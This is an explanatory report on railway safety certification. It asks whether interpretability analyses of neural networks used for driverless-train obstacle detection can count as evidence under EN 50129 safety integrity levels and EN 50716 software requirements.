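# Can interpretability evidence count toward certifying learned components in railway signalling?

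## Railway signalling and where learned components would enter it

Railway signalling is the equipment and software that keeps trains apart, sets the points that route them and tells them, or their drivers, when they may move. Because a fault can kill people, an assessor, who is a person or body independent of the project, must be satisfied that a new safety function meets its safety requirements. With ordinary software, the assessor can trace a requirement to the lines of code that carry it out. Engineers now want to use neural networks for some railway tasks. A network learns its behaviour from examples and stores it as numbers that nobody can read as instructions, but the assessor still has to approve it. Researchers have methods for analysing why a network gives the outputs it does, and the question is whether the results can count as part of the evidence for that approval.

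### What signalling does

Railways divide a line into blocks and, as a rule, let only one train into a block at a time, so they need to know which blocks hold a train. A track circuit detects a train by sending a small current through the rails. The train's wheels short the circuit, so the current stops reaching the receiver and the signalling treats the block as occupied. An axle counter detects a train by counting the axles that enter and leave the block.

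Interlocking is the logic that uses this information to determine whether a train may move. Under an Australian operating rule, RailSafe's *Running signal operation* (2024), a controlled signal can show "proceed" only if the points along the route are correctly set, no conflicting route is in force and, where the line has train detection, the block ahead is empty. A signaller may request any route, but the signal clears only when those conditions hold.

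Train protection guards against the driver's mistakes. The European Train Control System (ETCS) monitors a train's position and speed against the limits that apply to it. According to the EU's rail agency, ERA (2022), the on-board computer uses a mathematical model of the brakes and the track ahead to predict how the train would slow down. It commands the brakes if the train would otherwise exceed a limit.

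Engineers design these systems so that a broken part leaves the railway in a safe state. Network Rail tells British passengers that this is why faulty components often mean signals stuck at red and late trains. In a track circuit, current at the receiver means "no train". A cut cable stops the current, as a train would, so the section shows as occupied. Rail Engineer calls it a "right-side failure" when a flooded track circuit turns a signal red with no train present. Safe failure is not automatic, though. After a power cut, some axle counters restart unable to detect a train already standing in the section, and staff have to reset them by hand.

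A failure that leaves the railway in an unsafe condition is called a "wrong-side failure". The Office of Rail and Road's *Signalling system evolution and historical context* gives the Clapham Junction accident of December 1988 as an example. A loose wire left over from renewal work kept a signal from turning red, and 35 people died.

Conventional railway signalling relies on explicit rules or on physics. Engineers can specify what a correct interlocking does and check the software against that specification. In *Safe and Secure Future AI-Driven Railway Technologies*, Seisenberger, ter Beek and colleagues (2022) describe an industry used to software whose behaviour is fully predictable, explainable and verifiable, and they see AI's explainability problems as conflicting with that expectation.

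### Grades of automation and the missing driver

The main reason for using neural networks is to run trains without drivers, who are in short supply. The industry measures progress towards this on the grade of automation (GoA) scale. The table follows the definitions in Fraunhofer IKS's *Safe.trAIn* and adds a last column for the task that matters most here.

| Grade | How the train runs | Who watches the track ahead |
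| --- | --- | --- |
| GoA 0 | A driver drives by sight, with no automation | Driver |
| GoA 1 | A driver drives, with some technical assistance | Driver |
| GoA 2 | The train drives itself between stops; the driver starts it and works the doors | Driver |
| GoA 3 | No driver; an attendant works the doors and can take over | The system |
| GoA 4 | No driving staff on board; a control centre can intervene | The system |

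The safety argument barely changes up to GoA 2. Software controls speed and stopping, but ERA's *ETCS control elements (CNT)* classifies these as non-safety functions because ETCS and other safe systems still enforce the limits. Main lines can therefore adopt GoA 2 without any neural network in a safety role. Siemens Mobility's *Siemens Demonstrates the Nordic Region's First Automated Train Drive* (March 2026) announced automatic operation over ETCS on a Finnish main line.

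The step to GoA 3 is different because it removes the driver, and a new function has to take over watching the track. Signalling detects trains but generally does not detect a child, a fallen tree or a car on the rails, because the driver has always looked out for those. *safe.trAIn* (Zeller, 2025), a Siemens keynote on the German research project of the same name, describes obstacle detection in a natural environment as the key technical challenge. It divides the task into two aims: detecting heavy obstacles that could injure the passengers, and detecting people on the track whom the train could hit.

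Driverless metros run in a protected environment, and *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains* (Thomas and Conrad, 2025) concludes that open railways can take over only selected safety objectives from them. Copenhagen now plans to run its 170 km suburban network without drivers, and Siemens gives 2033 as the date for full automation. The operator, DSB, rejected platform screen doors across the network as too costly and disruptive. It wants sensors at the platforms instead, but told Railway Gazette International (2026) that such technology "is not readily available on the market".

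Most of the evidence about neural networks in safety-related railway functions concerns on-board obstacle detection, which is not signalling in the classical sense because it sets no routes and protects no block. This is because interlocking and train protection already work, using software that people can specify and verify, so there is little to gain by replacing them with something opaque, whereas detecting and classifying obstacles is hard to formalise, as Thomas and Conrad note. No engineer can write down what every person on a track looks like, so projects train a network on pictures instead.

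### Learned components in use and on trial

A learned component is a part of a system, usually a neural network, whose behaviour comes from training on data. Railways already use some every day, mainly to inspect and to warn. *How Swiss Rail uses AI to find track defects* (Le News, 2026) reports that Swiss Federal Railways examines its track with diagnostic trains and AI instead of sending staff to walk it. IMechE describes a similar scheme in Britain, set up by Hitachi Rail, Network Rail and the operator LNER, that uses a camera in the cab of a passenger train to find overhanging trees and other places that need maintenance. A missed defect can still be serious, but no train brakes or proceeds on the output of these components.

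China has gone further with surveillance from the trackside. In August 2026 an official of the National Railway Administration said that a system combining video and radar automatically recognises people and objects intruding on high-speed lines. *人工智能+铁路应用场景，国家铁路局有新动作* (安, 2026) reports 56,000 connected cameras and nearly 310,000 valid alarms handled by April 2026. The alarm figure counts only alarms that staff dealt with, so it doesn't show how many intrusions the system missed. An assessor would need to know that before letting the system take over from a driver in watching the line.

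Traffic management is a less risky candidate for learned components. Seisenberger and colleagues list optimal scheduling among the systems they expect AI to make possible. A poor decision about which train goes first delays trains by minutes, since the interlocking still blocks conflicting routes.

Localisation, working out where the train is, can matter more, because a driverless train measures its stopping points from its own position. Thomas and Conrad include it among the uses of on-board perception, but it need not involve learning. A Dutch test train found its starting position with ordinary geometry, by comparing its distances to the nearest balises (transponders fixed in the track).

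*Results of automatically stabling a train* (Braakman, Lammers and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-documented recent case, in which the Dutch operator NS and the train builder CAF ran a converted passenger train at GoA 4 between Hengelo and Enschede from June to September 2025. The train completed 49 runs, about 392 km in total, in mixed traffic, with a safety driver but no passengers on board. Its perception system had to detect lineside signals as well as obstacles. Reading signals is the task closest to signalling itself, because if the system mistakes a red signal for green, the train can enter track that the interlocking has not cleared for it, unless train protection catches the error.

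To detect obstacles, a neural network trained on 8,835 images marked people, trains, road vehicles and buffer stops in the camera picture. A second network estimated the path of the track as far as the first switch. Conventional software then placed each object relative to the rails. Any object between the rails or within half a metre of them set a limit the train must not pass, as a red signal does. An object farther out, up to 1.5 m from the rails, only slowed the train.

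Here a learned component does carry responsibility, at least while nobody else is looking, and the trial shows how narrow its competence still was. The stereo camera used in the runs detected a person consistently out to about 50 m. The distance needed to stop is

d = v·t + v²/(2a),

where v is the speed, t the reaction time (the team assumed one second) and a the deceleration (1.1 m/s²). At 34 km/h this comes to 50 m, so that is roughly the fastest the train could go and still stop for a person seen at the limit of the range. At 80 km/h, the top speed of the test runs, it needs 247 m. At the line's 125 km/h the same formula gives about 580 m.

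Braakman and colleagues report no missed obstacles during the runs, though safety drivers had to step in early in the campaign when the train approached obstacles. In a separate set of 600 validation images, the network missed some objects, mainly those that were distant or in crowded scenes. All the runs took place in daylight, mostly in dry weather. The staged tests of the detection range for people used a mannequin in an adult-size reflective vest to represent the people the system would encounter in a shunting yard.

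The Dutch design also shows why the principle of failing safe does not carry over to learned components. When the perception unit reported a fault or the train lost its position, the train braked and stayed where it was, which is a traditional right-side failure. But when a network fails to detect a person, it produces the same output as it would for an empty track, on time and with no fault to report.

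German engineers have so far kept learned components out of safety-relevant obstacle detection. In September 2026 a converted Siemens regional train made what Euronews' *Neues Projekt von Siemens* (2026) called the first fully automated run in an open railway system. Siemens' *AutomatedTrain showcases the future of driverless rail travel* describes the train travelling from the depot to its starting station and detecting obstacles on the way. *AutomatedTrain* (2025), from Deutsche Bahn's digitalisation programme Digitale Schiene Deutschland, states that under current standards the project plans no safety-relevant functions based on AI. The train therefore does not classify what it detects and reacts the same way to every object on the track. After an automatic stop, a person decides whether the train may continue.

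This is hard to reconcile with Zeller's assumption, a few months earlier, that only machine learning can deliver obstacle detection. The difference probably lies in the task. AutomatedTrain covers empty trains at up to 40 km/h, with no level crossings, and ETCS rules out collisions with other trains. A train going to its depot can stop for a cardboard box, but a train on a busy passenger line cannot do so often, and Thomas and Conrad list avoiding unjustified emergency braking among the safety goals. That is a reason to distinguish boxes from people, and so to use a learned component. Siemens is itself developing a platform system that classifies what it detects on the track. The system distinguishes trains from foreign items, such as people or boxes, evaluates whether the situation is a safety risk and can trigger a reaction through the train control system. Siemens Mobility's *Perception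 systems for railways* says that this system and its on-board counterpart are in field testing.

*How can Artificial Intelligence and railway safety be reconciled?* (2026), from the safety-engineering firm CLEARSY, proposes a way to use a neural network without relying on it for safety. The network suggests an answer, for example that the track in an image is free, and an independent controller tests that answer against rules such as the gauge and curvature of the rails. The safety case then rests on the controller alone. This arrangement is attractive where such rules exist, but people have no geometry comparable to the known gauge of rails. If the controller cannot detect that the network has missed a person, safety still depends partly on the network.

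### Explanations for the assessor

Interpretability is the extent to which a person can work out why a learned component gives its outputs. Explainability usually means accounting for those outputs, often one at a time and after the component has produced them. Railway engineers use the two words almost interchangeably. Interpretability evidence is the results of such analysis when someone offers them to support a safety claim.

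Zeller describes the aim as showing that a system gives the right results for the right reasons. For example, a network that had learned to find people by their reflective vests would pass every test with the Dutch mannequin but might miss a trespasser in a dark coat. Nothing suggests that the Dutch network worked this way, and it also detected people near platform edges. Still, an analysis of what the network responds to might rule out this possibility, which the mannequin tests alone could not.

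Explanations also go to the people who run the railway, for a different purpose. The Dutch train had a screen that showed test staff and drivers what the system was detecting. The Siemens platform system lets an operator see the exact location of an alarm on video. An operator has perhaps a few seconds to decide whether a single alarm is real, whereas an assessor has to judge, before approval, how the component will behave in situations that have not happened yet. Certification depends on how well explanations support the assessor's judgement. AI-on-Demand Platform's *Moving from automated trains to autonomous trains* (2023), an account of a railway case, suggests that explainability may help show certification authorities that AI-based sensors "are properly trained and work as expected".

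Four parties take part in an approval. The supplier builds the system and prepares the safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The railway, which may run the trains or own the track, defines what the system is for and operates it afterwards. The assessor judges independently whether the system meets the safety requirements. The authority, a public body, decides whether the system may enter service.

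In safe.trAIn, several of Germany's TÜV inspection companies acted as assessors and, according to Fraunhofer IKS, prepared a conceptual assessment. Zeller's keynote describes the difficulty they faced. A railway function has to meet the same safety requirements whether or not it uses AI, but machine learning has its own metrics and thresholds. Zeller asks of these metrics and thresholds, "Is this really 'evidence'? For what?"

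## How a railway function gets its safety integrity level

The evidence in a safety case has to show that a function meets its safety integrity level (SIL). The four levels, SIL 1 to SIL 4, state how dependable a safety function must be, and the railway standards add a grade below SIL 1 called Basic Integrity. The level depends on what could happen if the function fails. *Partnerspezifischer Schlussbericht* (Röhrig, 2025), the final report on safe.trAIn from the assessor TÜV Rheinland, concludes that the existing rules for the whole system apply unchanged even when some components use machine learning.

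For signalling, those rules are in EN 50129, a European standard for safety-related electronic systems (NEN, 2018). A companion standard, EN 50126-2, gives methods for deriving SILs. According to the Estonian standards body EVS (2017), it allows SILs only for electronic functions and sets no targets for particular railway applications. So neither standard specifies how often a train may fail to detect a person on the track, and somebody has to derive that figure.

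### From hazard to integrity level

The railway first defines the system and its surroundings and lists the hazards, the conditions that could lead to an accident. Analysts then work out the possible consequences of each hazard and set a tolerable hazard rate (THR), the highest hourly rate at which the hazard may occur. According to NEN's text, the list of hazards and rates typically also divides responsibility between the railway, which decides what is tolerable, and the supplier, whose system must stay within those limits. Both the railway's work and the supplier's need an independent safety assessment.

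The supplier traces each hazard to the functions whose failure would cause it. Each function gets a tolerable functional failure rate (TFFR), the highest hourly rate of dangerous failure allowed for that function. If only one function's failure can cause the hazard, as with the movement of a set of points, its TFFR equals the THR. If the failure of any one of several functions can cause the hazard, their failure rates add up, so each function's TFFR is only a share of the THR.

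Sometimes two functions can each prevent the hazard alone. At a level crossing, for example, the barriers and the lights each keep road users off the track. Both would have to fail before the hazard arises, so each can have a looser target. EN 50129 allows this only if the two functions use different approaches or technologies, neither relies on the other's output, and no common cause can disable both.

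The last step is to look up the TFFR in a table. The right-hand column below restates each band as a number of hours.

| TFFR per hour | Level | One dangerous failure allowed per |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | SIL 4 | 100 million to 1 billion hours |
| 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | SIL 3 | 10 million to 100 million hours |
| 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | SIL 2 | 1 million to 10 million hours |
| 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | SIL 1 | 100,000 to 1 million hours |

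A safety function with a target looser than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour falls under Basic Integrity. If the target is stricter than 10⁻⁹, the supplier has to split the function into independent parts or combine SIL 4 methods with other protective measures. At 10⁻⁹ per hour, one set of points working round the clock would fail dangerously about once in 114,000 years, and a railway with 10,000 sets would have one such failure about every 11 years.

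A new edition of the standard appeared in May 2026, and the old one remains usable until May 2029. The foreword to BSI's *BS EN 50129:2026* (2026) lists the significant changes, which concern safety qualification tests, tools, cybersecurity, insulation and the techniques for Basic Integrity. The SIL table is not on the list, so its bands are very probably unchanged.

Once a function has a SIL, whatever carries out the function has to meet that level. Software for a SIL 3 function, for example, has to meet SIL 3. A neural network used for obstacle detection therefore has to meet the SIL assigned to that function.

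### Random and systematic failures

EN 50129 distinguishes two types of failure. A random failure is a hardware failure that occurs by chance, such as a chip burning out, and engineers can estimate its rate from field data. A systematic failure comes from a human mistake in specification, design, manufacture, installation, operation, maintenance or modification, and recurs whenever the same conditions recur. The loose wire at Clapham Junction was a systematic failure because it came from an installation mistake.

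The standard is based on the view that "it is not feasible to quantify systematic failures". A manufacturer can estimate how long a relay will last, but nobody has a comparable figure for how often a specification will be wrong. A SIL therefore combines a numerical limit on random failures with a set of methods for preventing or catching systematic mistakes. EN 50129 sets out these methods in tables by level.

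To earn a SIL, a supplier has to both meet the quantified target and follow the methods. NEN's text names four conditions: quality management, safety management, technical safety and the quantified target. Once the supplier has followed the methods for a given SIL, it need not consider systematic failures again when it shows that the function achieves its TFFR. So a calculated failure rate of, say, 10⁻⁹ per hour for a conventional interlocking describes its hardware, while confidence in its software comes from how people specified, wrote and checked it.

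This division is awkward for a trained network because almost every fault it can have is systematic. Training fixes the network's parameters, so the same image always produces the same output afterwards. If the network misses a man crouching in a dark coat at dusk, it will miss him again the next day if he crouches in the same place in the same light. The cause lies in the choice of training images, the labels or the training itself, rather than in a worn-out part. The hardware can still fail at random, through a memory error or a dead camera, and ordinary methods cover that.

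Röhrig says that the nature of systematic faults is a central difference between machine learning and classical systems, and that preventive measures cannot avoid these faults in machine learning as they do in classical systems. Nearly all of an assessor's concerns about a neural network therefore fall under the part of the SIL that covers systematic faults. That part is not quantified, and its methods depend on people having written the software to a specification.

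Duplication doesn't solve the problem either, although it is the usual way to get very low failure rates out of ordinary hardware. For two identical items that must both fail before the function does, EN 50129 gives the approximation

FFR ≈ 2 × FR² × SDT,

where FFR is the hourly failure rate of the pair, FR the hourly failure rate of one item, and SDT the "safe down time", the time it takes to detect a fault and force a safe state. Take two items that each fail once in 10,000 hours. If faults come to light within an hour, the pair fails at 2 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, which is 5,000 times better than one item alone. If detection takes 1,000 hours, the standard puts the result at only about 10⁻⁵, ten times better than one item.

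The gain depends on the two items failing independently and on the first failure being detected. Two copies of the same network miss the same person, and neither reports a fault. EN 50129 therefore allows credit for identical items only against random failures. To gain anything against systematic failures, a supplier needs different detectors, for instance a camera and a laser scanner, and an argument that they do not share blind spots. If each detector misses 10% of people, both miss 1% when the misses are unrelated, but 10% when they miss the same people. Knowing what each detector responds to might help an assessor decide which case is closer.

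### Three ways to accept a risk

The standards do not specify how much risk is acceptable. In the EU, the common safety method, a 2013 regulation on risk evaluation and assessment, gives a railway three ways to decide. It can follow a code of practice, a widely accepted set of rules that controls the hazard. It can compare the new system with a reference system, one already in use and accepted as safe. Or it can estimate the risk explicitly and compare the result with a target.

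In *Safety analysis for ATO functions*, Foreste, Viacava and colleagues (2025) tried all three on the functions that would drive a GoA 3 or 4 train and react to incidents. They worked within R2DATO, a European research project on train automation, and left perception to another group. Codes of practice covered some hazards. For example, the ETCS specifications fully control overspeeding and travelling beyond the authorised stopping point, provided the input data are correct. Other codes were less useful because their writers assumed a driver in the cab. The team found no suitable reference system for any hazard, and used explicit estimation for most of them.

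Codes of practice offer even less for obstacle detection. According to Thomas and Conrad, no industry has a universal set of rules for safety-critical systems that use machine learning, though some railway rules could support an explicit estimate. Codes may still cover individual hazards. In the conference volume *SRSS 2023 Tagungsband* (2023), Kinas and colleagues describe using codes of practice in ATO-Risk, a German study of risk acceptance for automated trains.

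*Sichere KI am Beispiel fahrerloser Regionalzug*, Siemens Mobility's final report on safe.trAIn by Meller, Waschulzik and Weiß, says that driverless metros have run for more than ten years but are a poor reference system for open lines because they run in a protected environment. The remaining reference system is the human driver, who does the job today on the same lines at a level of safety that the public accepts.

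Explicit estimation is always available, but it requires more work and more assumptions. The common safety method supplies targets for technical failures that could lead directly to an accident. If the accident could kill several people, the failure may occur at most 10⁻⁹ times per hour. If the accident would affect very few people and kill at least one, the limit is 10⁻⁷. Foreste and colleagues added limits of 10⁻⁶ for injuries without deaths and 10⁻⁵ for a possible minor injury.

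The analyst may relax these starting values where something outside the function could also keep its failure from causing an accident. Foreste and colleagues call such things barriers, and include technical systems, staff and physical circumstances. For instance, a train standing in a station with its holding brake off rolls away only if the track slopes. A barrier counts only if it is fully independent of the function.

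Without a driver, other functions also lose a barrier. The designers of the R2DATO train had assumed that its driving module, which controls traction and braking, could stay at Basic Integrity, as it does with a driver on board. Foreste and colleagues could not confirm this for GoA 3 and 4. They found that some of the module's functions needed a SIL, and proposed either more independent barriers or supervision by another module.

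### The targets for driverless trains

Thomas and Conrad report that Jens Braband and colleagues (2023) used explicit estimation to set integrity objectives for selected automated driving functions. The objectives start at SIL 1 and reach SIL 3 in exceptional cases. These levels correspond to tolerable rates of dangerous failure between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁵ per hour.

Braband also worked on ATO-Risk, which the German Centre for Rail Traffic Research published in July 2023 as its research report 40. The study was meant to derive risk acceptance criteria for automated trains on the German main-line network, regardless of the technology inside them. Its planners chose a partly qualitative method because Germany lacked the data to estimate all the parameters of a fully quantitative one. Milius, Cogan and colleagues (2025) deal separately with the functional requirements for the train's sensors in *Funktionale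 Anforderungen an Sensorik und Logik einer ATO-Einheit*, written for the same centre.

Zeller gives the safe.trAIn project's overall aim as "as good as driver" and notes that regional trains rarely encounter obstacles. The project therefore set a different kind of target, a probability of failure on demand (PFD), which is the chance that a function fails when it is needed. The target is 1%, so the perception system may miss one obstacle in a hundred.

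The attraction of a PFD is that it corresponds to a figure that machine-learning engineers already use. Recall is the share of real objects that a detector finds:

recall = TP / (TP + FN),

where TP (true positives) counts the objects it found and FN (false negatives) those it missed. Zeller treats the PFD as one minus recall. If a test contains 1,000 people on the track and the system finds 990, recall is 99% and the PFD is 1%. The project planned to measure this offline, over a set of scenarios for which people had recorded what was really there.

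Recall depends on what counts as a detection. A train approaching a person takes many pictures, and missing the person in one of them may not matter if the system reacts to the next. A detection at 50 m is useless to a train that needs 500 m to stop. Zeller therefore wants hits and misses judged against the definition of the safety function. A recall target also doesn't limit false alarms. A system that braked at every image would have a PFD of zero, so a project needs a second target for false alarms to keep its trains moving.

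How the project arrived at 1% is less clear. Zeller presents the figure under comparison with a reference system, the driver, and cites ATO-Risk "and further analysis" as its basis. Thomas and Conrad list it under explicit estimation, as an extension of the work by Braband and colleagues. The difference matters to an assessor because a target based on the driver needs data about drivers, while one based on an explicit estimate needs data about accidents and barriers.

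### From a miss rate to an hourly rate

The railway SIL table in EN 50129 contains only hourly rates. Some other standards have a second column for probability of failure on demand (PFD). EN 50129 omits this column to make SILs less ambiguous, because most modern signalling works continuously and because engineers can model any on-demand system as a continuous one.

For obstacle detection, the simplest such model multiplies two figures:

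dangerous failures per hour = obstacles met per hour × chance of missing one.

Suppose, for illustration, that a train meets one obstacle in 10,000 operating hours and has a 1% chance of failing to detect it. The dangerous failure rate is then 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁶ per hour, at the strict end of the SIL 1 band. A fleet of 100 trains, each running 5,000 hours a year, would meet about 50 obstacles a year and fail to detect about one every two years.

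The next table varies the encounter rate. Its last column gives the miss chance that would meet the common safety method's 10⁻⁷ limit for an accident that kills one person or very few.

| One obstacle per | Dangerous failures per hour at a 1% miss chance | Where that falls | Miss chance needed for 10⁻⁷ per hour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 hours | 10⁻⁴ | Basic Integrity | 0.001% |
| 1,000 hours | 10⁻⁵ | Basic Integrity | 0.01% |
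| 10,000 hours | 10⁻⁶ | SIL 1, strict end | 0.1% |
| 100,000 hours | 10⁻⁷ | SIL 2, strict end | 1% |
| 1,000,000 hours | 10⁻⁸ | SIL 3, strict end | 10% |

Every row of the second column uses the same detector. The result moves from Basic Integrity to the SIL 3 band only because the line changes from one where people often cross the track to one where they almost never do. Foreste and colleagues describe the rarity of obstacles as working like a physical barrier. That rarity also lowers the hourly failure rate of a bad detector. On a line with one obstacle in a million hours, a train with no obstacle detection at all would "fail" at 10⁻⁶ per hour and so reach the numerical band for SIL 1, though nobody would call that a SIL 1 function. This is a good reason to set a PFD as well, and it shows why meeting the number alone does not earn a SIL under EN 50129.

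### How good is the driver?

Using the driver as the benchmark requires measuring drivers' performance. Thomas and Conrad describe this as difficult and still a subject of research, and a German working group addressed human performance in DIN SPEC 91516. The two figures Thomas and Conrad report support opposite conclusions.

The older approach assumes a human error probability of 10⁻³ per hour. Thomas and Conrad call this simplistic and say it would lead to comparatively high safety objectives for perception systems. Their remark makes sense only if 10⁻³ is the chance of error each time an obstacle appears, rather than per hour. That chance is 0.1%, ten times stricter than safe.trAIn's target. As an hourly failure rate, 10⁻³ would demand very little, because it is a hundred times looser than the limit of SIL 1.

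Thomas and Conrad cite Lahneche and colleagues (2024) for the newer estimate that drivers can avoid only about 30% of collisions even in good visibility. Drivers have limited chances to see an obstacle in time and react. On this evidence, a new system could fail to prevent about 70% of collisions and still match drivers, so a 1% PFD looks extremely strict.

But the 70% is a collision rate and the 1% is a miss rate, so they can't be compared directly. A driver who sees a car on a level crossing 300 m ahead and brakes at once may still hit it. That collision counts toward the 70%, but it wouldn't necessarily count as a miss for a perception system that also saw the car. Suppose that in 60 of 100 encounters no train could stop in time. A perfect detector would then prevent 40 collisions, and one with a 1% miss rate would prevent between 39 and 40. A fair comparison would require knowing how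 many of those 40 collisions a driver prevents, which can't be worked out from the 30% figure alone.

### Why the targets disagree

Thomas and Conrad describe the published safety objectives as partly diverging. Much of the divergence arises because the objectives measure different quantities. Braband and colleagues limit failures per hour for each function, safe.trAIn limits misses per obstacle, and Lahneche and colleagues count collisions that a driver can avoid. Converting between them requires an encounter rate and a stopping distance, which both vary from line to line. Each SIL band spans a factor of ten, so misjudging the encounter rate by that much shifts the function by a whole level. *Mainline Automatic Train Horn and Brake Performance Metric* (2023) reports that no widely accepted performance metric connects railway safety requirements with the work of AI developers, and proposes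 a preliminary one for obstacle detection.

Some of the disagreement is about whom the system should protect. A heavy obstacle can derail a train and kill many passengers, so it calls for the 10⁻⁹ limit before any barriers are taken into account. A person on the track is usually the only victim, which calls for 10⁻⁷. Zeller's keynote cites German operating rules that require the driver to protect the train from harm, and it appears to treat detecting people on the track as a capability driverless trains will probably need for public acceptance. Analysts can therefore reach different targets without making a mistake, depending on whether they start from today's rules or from what the public will tolerate.

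Agreeing on a PFD would not resolve the difficulty about systematic failures. Measuring recall quantifies these failures in a sense, because the network is fixed but the people and objects in front of it vary, and it misses some share of them. That share depends on both the network and the test scenarios. If 1% of the people in the tests are lying down, and the detector misses all of them but nobody else, it meets a 1% target for missed detections but still misses every person who has fallen onto the track. On a line where falls are common, its miss rate would be far above 1%. Recall alone does not distinguish this detector from one whose misses are spread across all kinds of people, so an assessor would have to find out which people it misses and why.

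## What evidence the railway standards ask for

A supplier who has to reach a safety integrity level (SIL) works with three standards from CENELEC, the European Committee for Electrotechnical Standardization. EN 50126 covers the whole system, including the steps that lead from a hazard to a SIL. EN 50129 covers electronic signalling systems and their hardware, and sets out the evidence a railway needs before it accepts one. EN 50716 covers the software, and lists what people must do and document to reach a SIL that has already been set.

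EN 50716, published by CENELEC as *Railway Applications* (2023), replaced EN 50128 for signalling software and EN 50657 for software on board trains. National standards that conflicted with it had to be withdrawn by 30 October 2026. An interlocking beside the track and an obstacle detector on a train now fall under the same software rules.

The other new text, CENELEC's *Railway Application* (2026), is the edition of EN 50129 that will fully replace the 2018 edition by 31 May 2029. It refers to EN 50716 for software and has a separate section on the safety report for Basic Integrity functions. Much of the detail about technical evidence has moved into a table, but the main headings for the safety case are the same as in 2018, so the safety case's structure has probably changed little.

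According to the introduction to EN 50716, there is no known way to prove that reasonably complex safety-related software is free of faults. Most of the evidence the standard requires is therefore documentation of how the software was developed. Annex A lists 47 documents, from the quality assurance plan to the assessor's report, although a project may combine some and may not need them all.

### One requirement from specification to release

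Conventional software on the Dutch test train applied the rule that an object between the rails, or within half a metre of them, sets a limit the train must not pass. Suppose a supplier had to implement that rule as SIL 3 software.

A Requirements Manager first writes the rule into the software requirements specification and links it to the system requirement it comes from. The wording has to be complete, precise and verifiable, so "near the track" would be too vague. A Tester then uses the specification to write tests for the finished software, with input values, expected outputs and pass criteria. In the standard's basic sequence, the Tester does this before anyone writes the program.

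A Designer then divides the software into components. One might calculate the distance from an object to the nearest rail, and another might set the limit. The Designer has to specify which values can pass between them and what happens at and beyond the boundary, for instance when the distance is exactly 0.5 m or negative. The Designer also describes each component's algorithms and data structures, down to single subroutines, and the Tester writes tests for each component.

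An Implementer turns the design into source code, which must be "readable, understandable and testable". The Tester runs the component tests. The team then combines the components step by step, tests them together and on the real hardware, and runs the overall tests on the complete software. The overall tests must cover normal operation, anticipated events and unwanted situations in which the system must act. A Verifier checks the output of each phase against that phase's requirements. At the end, a Validator judges whether the software fulfils its requirements and suits its purpose, and nobody may release it for operation without the Validator's authorisation.

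Traceability, which is mandatory at SIL 3 and SIL 4, connects these steps. An assessor can follow the half-metre rule forward to a component, its code and its tests, or go back from a line of code to the requirement it serves. If the supplier cannot trace some part of the design or code, it must show that the part does not affect safety. For prototypes and pre-existing software, the supplier may add the links after the code exists, but must then show that verification and validation are as effective as they would have been with traceability from the start.

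The roles are separate because people who test their own work can repeat their mistakes in the tests. If an Implementer read "half a metre" as the distance from the centre of the track and also wrote the tests, the tests would contain the same misreading and the software would pass. At SIL 1 and above, the people who specify, design or code a component must not be its Tester. However, the Verifier or Validator may accept tests by those people if the tests are fully documented and the reasons are recorded.

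At every level, including Basic Integrity, the Verifier and Validator must be different people from the Requirements Manager, Designer and Implementer. At SIL 3 and SIL 4, the Validator must not report to the project manager. The Assessor must be organisationally independent of the project team but may be employed by the supplier or the customer. Software at Basic Integrity does not need a software assessment.

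After any later change, the team has to take the software back to an appropriate phase and repeat all the phases that follow. If the railway changed the half-metre limit to 0.7 m, for example, the supplier would start again at the requirements specification.

### Ratings and approved combinations

Annex A of EN 50716 also lists techniques for each phase and rates them for each integrity level. SIL 1 and SIL 2 share the same ratings, as do SIL 3 and SIL 4. There are five ratings:

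- M (Mandatory): the supplier must use the technique.
- HR (Highly Recommended): the supplier uses it or records why it chose an alternative.
- R (Recommended): a weaker recommendation. The supplier can combine such techniques into a package.
- "-": no recommendation for or against.
- NR (Not Recommended): the supplier avoids the technique or records why it used it.

NR is therefore not a ban, which matters because machine learning has this rating at all four SILs.

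The ratings for analysing and testing a software component show how the system works.

| Technique | Basic Integrity | SIL 1 and SIL 2 | SIL 3 and SIL 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Formal proof | - | R | HR |
| Static analysis | - | HR | HR |
| Dynamic analysis and testing | HR | HR | M |
| Metrics | - | R | R |
| Test coverage for code | - | HR | HR |
| Performance testing | - | HR | HR |
| Interface testing | HR | HR | HR |

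A formal proof shows mathematically that a program meets its specification. Static analysis examines the code without running it, and can find instructions that the program never reaches or variables that it reads before they have a value. Dynamic testing runs the program on chosen inputs. Coverage measures how much of the code those tests run.

The half-metre rule shows why there are several kinds of coverage. Suppose the code sets a limit if the object is between the rails or at most 0.5 m from them. One test with an object between the rails runs every statement, which is enough for statement coverage. Branch coverage also needs a case where the program sets no limit, such as an object 2 m away. Both tests would still pass if the Implementer had typed 0.05 instead of 0.5. Compound condition coverage requires a third case, with the object outside the rails but within 0.5 m of them, and a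 test at 0.3 m would reveal the mistake.

The standard highly recommends statement coverage from SIL 1 upwards. For SIL 3 and SIL 4, it calls for path coverage, which follows whole routes through the code, or for branch coverage together with either compound condition or data flow coverage. Suppliers can measure coverage on single components or after combining them.

A supplier need not use every HR technique. Annex A names approved combinations, and for a SIL 3 or SIL 4 component there are two:

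- formal proof, dynamic testing and coverage
- static analysis, dynamic testing and coverage

At SIL 1 and SIL 2, coverage with either static analysis or dynamic testing is enough. If the supplier uses an approved combination and any other mandatory techniques, the Assessor "shall accept them as valid" and may question only whether the supplier applied them correctly, not whether they are effective. Suppliers of conventional software can therefore be fairly certain before they start which techniques the Assessor will accept.

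### Room for new kinds of evidence

No interpretability method appears in the tables for testing and analysis, so a supplier who wants to use one has to go through the standard's exceptions. Clause 4.8 requires a supplier who leaves out a highly recommended technique to record a rationale for the alternative. For a technique that isn't in the tables, clause 4.9 requires the supplier to justify its "effectiveness and suitability" for the particular requirement and for the overall objective of that part of the standard. The justification goes in the quality assurance plan or a document the plan refers to.

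If a supplier justifies a different set of techniques, the Assessor "may find this acceptable". Because the wording is "may" rather than "shall", the supplier risks doing all the work and still being refused, so CENELEC has good reason to advise involving the Assessor early. The Assessor may also ask for additional verification and validation work. For example, an Assessor who suspected that a network recognised people by their reflective vests could request an analysis of this.

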